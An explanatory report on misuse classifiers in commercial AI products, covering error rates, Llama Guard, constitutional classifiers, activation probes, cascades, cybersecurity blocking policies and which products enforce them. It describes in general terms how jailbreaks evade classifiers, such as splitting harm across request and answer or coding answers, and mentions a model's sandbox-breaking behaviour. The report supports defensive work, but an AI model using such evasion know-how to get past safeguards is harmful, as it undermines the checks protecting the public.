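# Misuse classifiers in commercial AI products: how widely they are used and whether they reduce harm

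## What a misuse classifier is and how its errors are counted

A misuse classifier is an automated system that judges whether a request to an AI model, or the model's answer, falls in a forbidden category, such as help with building a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. AI companies run classifiers alongside the large language models in their chatbots and coding tools. When a classifier flags something, the company's software can withhold the answer, send the request to a weaker model or pass the case to a human investigator. Classifiers are one type of misuse safeguard. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses that term for technical measures developers take to stop users getting harmful information or actions out of a model.

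A company can fairly easily measure how often a classifier is right on a set of test questions, but finding out whether it has prevented any harm is much harder, because that depends on who was asking and what they did after the refusal.

### A layer outside the model

Developers normally train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it. The same neural network produces both the refusals and the answers, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. A classifier is a separate system, usually a smaller one, that the developer can retrain without changing the main model. Anthropic did this in August 2026 with the biology classifier on its Claude Fable 5 model. It rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier on them so that ordinary health questions would set it off less often (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*,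 2026).

In an early test, described in the announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model alone refused 14% of them, and the model with classifiers refused over 95%. Trained refusals have improved since then, which leaves less for a classifier to add. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used different prompts, so their figures can't be compared directly. OpenAI still runs classifiers on top of the trained refusals, with offline detection as a third layer.

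### The path of one request

When a user asks for help writing ransomware, an input classifier checks the request before the model answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose input classifier immediately rejects a harmful request and logs the incident. If the request gets through, an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the research paper behind Anthropic's announcement, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built an output classifier that rescores the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word). It stops the answer as soon as the score passes a set limit, so the user may see only part of it.

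Some answers look harmless when read without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore switches to an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a two-stage version of this for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a probe (a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and uses very little compute) screens all traffic and escalates whatever looks related to hacking. A trained language model then assesses the escalated traffic, and its output and the probe's score together determine whether a request is blocked. On most interfaces, the user still gets an answer to a blocked request, but from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

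The consequences can extend beyond a single request. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. A human reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

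Some checks run only after the model has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude write a short assessment of each conversation right after it responds, giving the type of harm and a priority score for human review. The assessment comes too late to block the answer, but it can lead investigators to an account. Zhang and colleagues report that the method revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

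### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A classifier can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is harmless content that it flags, and a false negative is harmful content that it misses. Three ratios describe how often this happens and how much it matters:

- Recall is the number of harmful items that the classifier flags, divided by all harmful items.
- The false positive rate is the number of harmless items that it flags, divided by all harmless items.
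- The base rate is the number of harmful items divided by all items, harmful and harmless together.

Recall and the false positive rate have different denominators, and neither accounts for the base rate. A company can therefore report excellent values for both without showing what share of its alarms are correct.

Most classifiers give each request a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system acts. Some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a classifier whose scores separate the two groups better.

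Much of the overlap comes from dual use, meaning knowledge or work that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. In computer security, a company's own staff search its code for weaknesses in much the same way as an attacker would, and the text of a request often does not show which of them wrote it.

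Developers respond by choosing which error they prefer. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set a wide safety margin for Fable 5, deliberately having the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. In its scheme for cybersecurity requests, Anthropic puts penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems, under "high-risk dual use" and intends the classifiers to block it. A false positive rate measured against the developer's policy therefore doesn't include an honest tester's blocked request, even though the request was harmless and the tester would surely consider the block an error.

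Because changing the threshold changes both error rates, a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at which the developer measured it. To account for this, Cunningham and colleagues tuned several of the classifiers they compared to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then compared how robust they were. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Fable 5 catches 78% of potentially harmful conversations, and 94% of high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. "Potentially harmful" means that a stronger classifier had flagged the conversation, so the 78% measures agreement between two automated systems and excludes harmful conversations that both missed.

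### Why most flags can be wrong

If 10 out of a million exchanges are harmful, a classifier with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05% will flag 9.5 of them on average. It will also flag 0.05% of the other 999,990, or about 500. Of the roughly 510 flags, 9.5 are correct, which is a little under 2%.

Nothing is wrong with the classifier in this example. It leaves 99.95% of harmless exchanges alone. But harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, and a tiny share of an enormous number is still large. The same classifier looks very different at other base rates:

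| Harmful exchanges per million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 495 | 95% |

The 0.05% is realistic. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran their system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. That share includes every query the system would have refused, rightly or wrongly, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of the traffic. The base rate of 10 in a million is an assumption, and it is the least reliable number in the calculation because a company can only count the harmful exchanges it finds.

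Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose it raises recall from 95% to 99% and doubles the false positive rate to 0.1%. If 10 exchanges per million are harmful, the classifier catches 0.4 more of them per million and adds 500 false flags, or 1,250 for each extra catch. That would be unreasonable for spam, but a developer may well accept it when the risk is a biological weapon. Anthropic did something similar when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

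A company's response to a flag has to fit these odds. In the example, banning users on their first flag would ban about 50 innocent users for every guilty one, whereas a fallback would only give each of those 50 a somewhat worse answer. Waiting for repeated flags helps, but a virologist who asks virology questions all day can trigger the same classifier again and again. Repeated flags are therefore weaker evidence of bad intent than they would be if false alarms were random, in which case a harmless user with 100 exchanges would have about a one in 50,000 chance of getting three.

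In a two-stage classifier, the first stage can flag many exchanges because each flag only sends an exchange to a more accurate second stage. The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged about 5.5% of traffic, which would be intolerable if each flag meant a refusal.

### From a blocked answer to less harm

The 9.5 correct flags are blocked answers. A blocked answer reduces harm only if the user meant harm, the answer would have been good enough to help, the user did not get the same help from another tool or model, and the user did not find a way around the block. Different kinds of evidence bear on each condition.

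A novelist and a poisoner may send the same question, so the text alone does not show whether the user meant harm. A test set that labels the question "harmful" does not distinguish between the two users. Automated tests therefore show only whether a classifier recognises forbidden content. Evidence about intent comes from human review of flagged accounts, production data on false alarms, and the misuse reports in which companies describe users they investigated and banned.

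The next two conditions together make up uplift, the help a model gives a malicious actor beyond what other available tools give. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert gets significant uplift only if the model helps with the great majority of questions along the way and its answers are detailed, specific and reliably accurate, since a novice cannot check them. An expert who is missing one fact needs far less help. Researchers study this aspect of uplift by testing what an unguarded model can do and by grading how much of its detail remains in the answers people extract from a guarded one.

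How much a jailbreak helps an attacker depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak gives an attacker nothing. To test whether a jailbreak adds anything, evaluators can run the same task on other models. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cybersecurity tasks than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers consistently fire and Opus 4.8 then does the task. This comparison does not show how much Opus 4.8 itself helps an attacker.

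People can get round a block by opening a new account, using another company's product or finding a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, but a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a complicated project, such as making a chemical weapon, involves many separate questions. The main evidence on jailbreaks comes from red teaming, which is authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. Its results are usually counts of hours spent and questions answered. Conditions in Anthropic's public contest of February 2025 favoured the attackers because an automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. However, a released product faces far more people, and they can share what they find.

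Clymer and colleagues join these conditions in a formula. They estimate yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of serious attempts, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The uplift from a guarded model is R with the model available minus R with no AI model deployed. Safeguards enter through time. Say that an attacker with an unguarded model reaches an even chance of success after 30 days, and that getting past the classifiers takes 20 days more. The even chance now arrives on day 50, and anyone who would have given up on day 40 falls short of it. On this account a classifier can reduce harm even if a patient attacker eventually gets every answer.

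Hardly anyone has the numbers the formula requires, so experts have to guess how many people try to cause harm and how long they persist. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, so it omits any harm that safeguards prevent by deterring people from trying. It also suits long projects better than harms that take only a few requests, where a single failure to block a request may be enough.

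Comparing harm before and after a company changes its safeguards avoids the guesswork, because it measures the outcome directly and so covers every condition at once. But the models, the number of users and the attackers' other tools also change over the same months, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference in harm is due to the safeguards.

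## How Llama Guard and constitutional classifiers work

Llama Guard and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are language models that their developers retrained to label text as harmful or harmless. They differ mainly in how the developer specifies what is forbidden. Llama Guard receives a short list of hazard categories with every conversation, and its operator can edit the list. A constitutional classifier learns a longer and more detailed set of rules from training examples, so Anthropic has to retrain it when the rules change. In 2025, OpenAI published a newer design that works from whatever policy the operator writes.

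### Llama Guard

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023 as a guard model, meaning a language model trained to act as a classifier alongside any other model. Companies could already use moderation services built for online content, but Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Llama Guard* that these suited chatbots poorly. The services did not distinguish between users' prompts and models' answers. Each enforced one fixed policy, and customers could not retrain the underlying model because they had no access to it. Llama Guard is a retrained version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and anyone can download it.

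Each time Llama Guard runs, the operator's software fills in a template that contains the list of categories, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's, the conversation, and the required reply format. Llama Guard then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a second line with the codes of the violated categories. In an example from NVIDIA, a chipmaker that hosts Llama Guard 4, a user asks how to make a bomb and the reply is "unsafe" and "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons.

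The operator can also get a score. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. For Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as the score. If that probability is 0.3 and "safe" has the other 0.7, software that picks the more likely word lets the message through, but an operator who wants to catch more unsafe messages can flag every message that scores above 0.2. NVIDIA's sample code prints only the words, which amounts to a fixed threshold of about one half, so an operator who copies it can't trade false positives against false negatives.

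To score one category, the operator puts only that category in the template. The probability of "unsafe" then applies to that category alone, so scoring six categories this way takes six runs.

Inan and colleagues built the training data from the opening messages of conversations that Anthropic had published for research on harmlessness. One of Meta's Llama models wrote new replies, some compliant and some refusing, and Meta's red team labelled the messages and the replies. Three quarters of the 13,997 labelled pairs were for training and the rest for testing. The categories varied widely in size. Criminal planning had 3,915 prompts, and suicide and self-harm had 89. Guns and illegal weapons, which included chemical and biological weapons, had 166, or about 1% of the total.

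Inan and colleagues also trained the model to follow the list of categories in the template. In some training examples they deleted categories that the conversation did not violate, which left the correct answer unchanged. In others they deleted every category it violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". They shuffled the category numbers too, so that the model could not memorise them. As a result, the operator of an adult fiction site can remove the category for sexual content and expect Llama Guard to stop flagging such content.

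Adding a category is less certain to work, because Llama Guard has to apply a rule it wasn't trained on. The operator can write just a name and a description, or also include two to four examples, some of them harmless texts that resemble violations. An operator with enough labelled examples can instead train the model further on the new rules.

An operator can run Llama Guard on requests, answers or both. Checking the request stops a harmful exchange before the main model writes anything. Checking the answer lets the main model respond first, and nothing needs to be blocked if the response is safe. In Meta's internal tests, checking requests prevented more violations than checking answers but also caused more refusals.

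### Llama Guard's later versions

The first Llama Guard had six categories. Meta's *Llama Guard 2* lists 11, including privacy and intellectual property, and Llama Guard 3 added defamation and elections. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 3 comes in three sizes. The smallest has 1 billion parameters and can run on a user's device. The 8-billion-parameter version has a fourteenth category for abuse of code interpreters, the tools a chatbot uses to run programs. The 11-billion-parameter version can also process images.

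Meta released Llama Guard 4, which handles both text and images, on 29 April 2025 (NVIDIA, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, 2025). Meta made it by cutting down a larger model, Llama 4 Scout. Some of Scout's layers contain one shared sub-network that processes every token and 16 others that process only the tokens sent to them. Meta kept the shared sub-network, removed the other 16 and trained the remaining 12-billion-parameter model on safety data, with about three text examples for every one containing images.

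When Llama Guard 4 judges an answer, the template has to include the user's message, so in this mode it is an exchange classifier.

Meta still describes Llama Guard 4 as its latest safeguard model, although the company has since released newer open models, including Muse Glimmer (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). Other companies now publish guard models of the same type. Qwen (2025) released Qwen3Guard, which attaches a risk level to each verdict and can check an answer while the main model is still writing it. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a 3-billion-parameter model that covers more than text.

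Llama Guard's categories are broad and their descriptions short. Hacking, spyware and malware share one line under "non-violent crimes", next to fraud and arson. That line gives no criteria for distinguishing an attack on a company's network from a security test that the company ordered. Some other categories, such as defamation and false claims about elections, require factual knowledge, and Llama Guard 4's is limited to its training data. Meta recommends more complex systems where those hazards matter a lot.

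### From a constitution to a trained classifier

Anthropic took a different approach in January 2025, covering one dangerous field in much more detail. It starts with a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In the chemical weapons constitution that Sharma and colleagues used, forbidden content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. Allowed content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals. A classifier trained only on forbidden content could learn to flag all chemistry, and Sharma and colleagues found that including allowed content was essential for keeping refusals down.

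Next, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" language model, which it has not trained to refuse, to turn the constitution into training examples. The model writes requests that span the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Because the examples are synthetic, Anthropic can produce many of them without waiting for real users to ask dangerous questions, and it can generate new ones directly from a new rule in the constitution.

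The synthetic requests are too plain to train a robust classifier, because people who want forbidden answers disguise their questions. Sharma and colleagues therefore made altered copies by translating and paraphrasing the examples, varying the instructions around them, applying known jailbreak techniques, and combining several of these changes. Each copy kept its label because the meaning stayed the same. The researchers also gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it invent new ones. To reduce false positives, they added harmless requests and answers collected from contractors.

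They then fine-tuned two language models on this material, one as an input classifier and the other as an output classifier. The input classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a code, because the output classifier doesn't see the request and might not be able to read a coded answer.

The output classifier has the harder task, because it must decide whether an answer is harmful before the answer is finished. Its training minimises

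L = λ × L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over every token t

where y is 1 if the whole text is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and p_t is the classifier's estimate, after reading the first t tokens, that the whole text will turn out to be harmful. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L_NTP is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. It keeps the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely, and λ sets how much it counts. Since the sum covers every token, the classifier earns a lower penalty by recognising early where an answer is heading.

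In use, the first score above the threshold stops the answer. Say that the threshold is 0.6 and the scores for four successive tokens would be 0.02, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.30. The answer stops at the third token, and the lower fourth score never comes into play. What counts is therefore the highest score so far. Training directly on the highest score gave better results but could be unstable, because only one token in each answer then affects the training. Sharma and colleagues started with the individual scores s_t and shifted gradually to the running maximum:

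p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t)

with ω rising from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

The two classifiers have separate thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. One limit was that the pair could raise the refusal rate on the longer conversations in WildChat by no more than half a percentage point. The code that stops a flagged answer also needs testing, because in an early trial a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

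Sharma and colleagues found that simply instructing Claude to act as a classifier was more expensive and less robust than fine-tuning a model for the job. Fine-tuning let them use a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers can also fix a weakness in a fine-tuned classifier by adding examples of it to the training data. In general, the classifiers improved with a larger underlying model, more training data and more kinds of altered copies.

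### Reading the request and the answer together

An attacker could get past the 2025 system by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. For Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then checks the answer in the context of the request, in small batches of tokens as the main model writes.

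This took no new training method, because the existing input classifier already worked well as an exchange classifier. But it required about 50% more computation, because a model the size of Claude Haiku now had to process the answers instead of a small model.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, the two-stage arrangement that Fable 5.1 also uses. The average cost per exchange is

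c1 + e × c2

where c1 is the cost of the cheap first check, c2 the cost of the expensive second one and e the share of exchanges escalated. As an illustration with invented numbers, let the cheap check cost 1 unit and the expensive one 20, and let 5% of exchanges go on to the expensive check. The average is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units, a tenth of the cost of running the expensive check on everything. If the cheap classifier were so jumpy that it escalated half of all exchanges, the average would be 11 units and half of the saving would be gone.

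The formula fits the figures that Cunningham and colleagues give for their first cascade. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic was escalated. With c2 set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of it, the same share they report. The way to save more compute was to reduce the amount the first classifier used.

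In a cascade, the second classifier, which uses more compute, also can't catch harmful exchanges that the first one misses, because it only examines those the first one escalates. If the first classifier escalates 90% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data.

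### Probes that use the main model's own activations

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. These are normally used to compute the next token and then discarded. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of them and converts it to a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p_t = σ(w · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t denotes the activations at token t, w the learned weights, and b a learned constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

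This takes very little computation, since the main model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. With a probe as the first check, c1 is close to zero and the cascade's computation is about e × c2. At the final system's escalation rate of 5.5%, the formula gives 0.055 instead of 0.43, an eightfold reduction that matches the one Cunningham and colleagues report.

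A probe that scores every token can easily raise a false alarm on one odd word. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over 16 tokens during training, so only a sustained signal counts. (In deployment they use a running average, which needs less memory.)

They also changed how the training penalises errors. Imagine two answers with the same harmless opening, of which only one turns dangerous later. If every token counts equally, the training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% for the opening, since half of the texts that begin this way are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's penalty by

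w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_k / τ), summed over every token k

where z_t is the averaged raw score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The opening has low scores and so hardly counts. A high score in a harmless answer receives a lot of weight, and the probe learns to avoid it. This suits a system in which a single alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

For escalated exchanges, the final system decides whether to block by adding 0.55 times the probe's raw score to 0.45 times the score of a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The combination beat either classifier alone because the two tended to make different mistakes. Two separate text classifiers were more alike, and combining them helped less.

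Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also claims that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on cost. Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe alone with other classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, so nobody in that test was trying to fool the probe. Human attackers later tested the complete system, of which the probe was one part. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

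A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so each new model needs its own. For *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 open models, using between 32 and 1 million labelled examples. They measured error as how often a probe ranks a harmless example above a harmful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On a test of recognising false statements, the lowest error a probe could reach fell by about 14% with each doubling of model size within the Qwen2.5 family. Probes on larger models also needed fewer labels. On the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, a probe took 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, while one on the 72-billion-parameter model took 240. If the pattern holds for the much larger commercial models, retraining a probe for each release should not need much data.

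A model's developer can read its activations, but a company that uses the model through an API usually can't. That company can still use a guard model, which needs only the text.

### Models that read the operator's own policy

A conventional classifier learns from labelled examples and never receives the policy that the labellers followed. It has to infer the rules from the labels, so a change of policy requires new labels and new training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that avoids this relabelling and retraining by taking a written policy as input, along with the text to be classified. The model reasons in writing about how the policy applies and then gives a verdict. The policy can cover anything. For example, a video game forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, and a shopping site could use it to find fake reviews.

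OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, both free to download and modify. The larger has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, and it fits on a single high-end graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. Both are open versions of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained that tool by reinforcement learning, giving it policies to apply and rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

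Llama Guard also reads its rules at run time, but it answers immediately, while gpt-oss-safeguard reasons first. The reasoning helps with long or unfamiliar policies, and a developer can read it to see why the model flagged something, but it makes the model slow and expensive to run. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard where a harm is new, labelled examples are scarce or the distinctions are too fine for a small classifier, and where speed matters less.

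OpenAI also uses a cascade to save compute. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers flag everything on the topic, and Safety Reasoner then checks it against a detailed policy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that their own first check looks for jailbreak attempts rather than a topic. This difference affects e, the share of exchanges escalated. A biology filter would escalate few conversations on a general chatbot but nearly all of a biology company's traffic.

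### Where to draw the line in a dual-use field

All these designs need someone to decide what to forbid. After it restored access to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers use:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
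| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
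| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Some of the activities Anthropic prohibits are useful to defenders. Security teams, for instance, regularly practise hiding from their own security software. Anthropic prohibits these activities because it judges that they help attackers far more than defenders, or that they could do very serious damage.

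Whether a high-risk dual-use request is legitimate depends on who is doing the work and who authorised it. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't verify either, since anyone can type that they have permission, and better training data won't solve this. For now, Anthropic blocks the whole category, and it says it needs better ways to identify legitimate users before it can allow more.

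Anthropic wants to allow most searches for software flaws because it believes defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds and reports a flaw. It aims to block searches for flaws so complex that normally only top experts find them, and it blocks the automatic writing of exploits. How Anthropic classifies a request depends partly on what other models can do. When several widely available models can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic moves requests to find it from high-risk to low-risk dual use.

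Anthropic gives the classifier a safety margin, so it also blocks requests that are probably harmless. If a classifier estimates the chance that a request is harmful, a threshold of 50% blocks only requests that are more likely harmful than not. A threshold of 5% also blocks requests between 5% and 50%, and that band is the safety margin. (These percentages are invented, as Anthropic has not published its own.) Much of low-risk dual use falls inside the margin, along with some benign requests, so Fable 5 answers only requests that look very clearly safe.

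The system also blocks requests that fall in the margin, so it may still stop a harmful request whose danger the classifier underestimates. The margin also reduces the damage from weak jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets requests only slightly past the boundary unlocks only those nearest to it, and with a wide margin those are probably harmless. Anthropic classed the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 as minor ones of this kind. The margin gives little protection against a jailbreak that makes a plainly dangerous request look innocent, because that request falls outside the margin.

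For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch. It expected the false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. At first, it blocked almost every biology query. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers.

Anthropic narrowed the biology margin in that month's update by training a better classifier. The rewritten constitution describes harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Before release, Anthropic verified that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. After the update, Fable 5 could interpret a patient's lab results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable Claude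 Opus 5.

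## Which products use misuse classifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI run misuse classifiers for biology and hacking on their most capable models, and ordinary customers cannot turn them off. The large cloud platforms offer filters for more general content, such as hate speech and violence, but their defaults differ. Microsoft turns its filters on, Google leaves the adjustable ones off for recent Gemini models, and Amazon expects each customer to set one up. Guard models such as Llama Guard are free to download, but they only filter content once a developer connects them to a product.

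A claim that a product "has" a classifier can describe very different situations. A company may offer a classifier that few customers use. One developer may download a classifier for a single experiment, while another may turn one on but only log its results. The strictest arrangement is enforcement, where a flag triggers consequences that the customer cannot turn off.

Outsiders can observe blocking directly. Developers who use Google's models through the Gemini API receive an error code when a filter blocks a request. Google's *Safety settings* lists the codes, which include "jailbreak" and "prohibited_content". Users of Claude Fable 5 get a notice whenever an older model answers in its place. A classifier that only logs gives users no such signal, so the public has to rely on the company's account of it. Press coverage isn't always an independent check. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level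 model for general use*, for example, drew on Anthropic's announcement and an interview with one of its executives.

### Biology in 2025, hacking in 2026

Early commercial filters did general content moderation. In July 2024, Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data, launched Cortex Guard (Snowflake, 2024). This filter removes AI answers that contain violent crime, hate, sexual content, self-harm and similar material. Llama Guard's categories were about as broad, and weapons was one of them.

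The first big change came in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on constitutional classifiers for Claude Opus 4. Its earlier models had only baseline protections, such as training to refuse dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new classifiers blocked only a narrow class of requests and answers. Anthropic designed them to stop people from getting help with a whole weapons project. It did not design them to block single well-known facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, or to address other kinds of misuse. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the classifiers, and it kept the option of removing them.

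OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and use other tools. OpenAI put a two-stage biology monitor on all of the agent's traffic. The monitor scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. It lets general explanations of biology through and blocks two kinds of content:

- help that has hardly any use except in making weapons, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders
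- practical help with designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating biological agent, even though vaccine researchers need some of the same help

OpenAI also bans people who try to use the agent to create a biological threat, and it may report extreme cases to the police.

OpenAI decides on safeguards model by model, so a product name such as "GPT-5" or "ChatGPT" does not reliably show which classifiers are running. Under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating dangerous capabilities, a model is "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and later gpt-5-thinking as High. In March 2026, it concluded from a laboratory trial with novices that GPT-5 had not reached that level, so it did not rate the similar GPT-5.4 mini as High, although it gave that model its full safety training. Later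 and more capable models kept the High rating.

OpenAI introduced its safeguards against hacking in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It looked for suspicious users and moved them to a less capable model. In March, with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI ended these downgrades and began to block individual messages, but only on services with zero data retention, where it does not keep conversations and its investigators cannot read them later. Members of OpenAI's trusted access programme, which relaxes some safeguards for vetted users, are exempt from the blocks. On all other services, OpenAI monitors use and acts against malicious accounts afterwards. It may warn the user, restrict access to the model's hacking abilities, or suspend or ban the account.

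The same request can therefore be blocked for one customer and only count towards an account review for another. Many people also use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps. If an app's maker attaches an identifier for each user, OpenAI can act against one abusive person. Without the identifier, action against the app's account could affect all of the app's users.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of hacking. For GPT-6 Astra, it extended its monitoring of high-risk users so that it can consider more than one conversation. OpenAI also runs monitors on all external traffic in which Astra uses tools, but these are not misuse classifiers because they look for unauthorised behaviour by the model itself. A user whose task suddenly stops may not know which system stopped it.

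Anthropic's blocking of hacking requests also dates from 2026, or very shortly before. The June 2026 announcement of Fable 5 includes a chart comparing how well several Claude models resist jailbreaks, and Anthropic notes in the caption that Opus 4.6 has no blocking safeguards for cybersecurity. Anthropic says this only about Opus 4.6, so the later Opus 4.7 and 4.8 probably blocked some hacking requests before Fable 5 arrived.

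Fable 5's classifiers covered much more than Opus 4's had. They flagged most requests related to biology and chemistry, where earlier models had blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. They also covered a wide range of offensive hacking tasks. A third classifier targeted distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. Distillation is an unusual target for a misuse classifier because each question may be harmless on its own. In all three areas, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 instead.

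Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June and restored it in July. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the November 2026 version, Fable 5.2, still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos without vetting, but only inside Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws.

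The table lists these changes in order. In every row, the safeguards run by default.

| Product | Field | Response to a flag | Who can lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Block | Anthropic |
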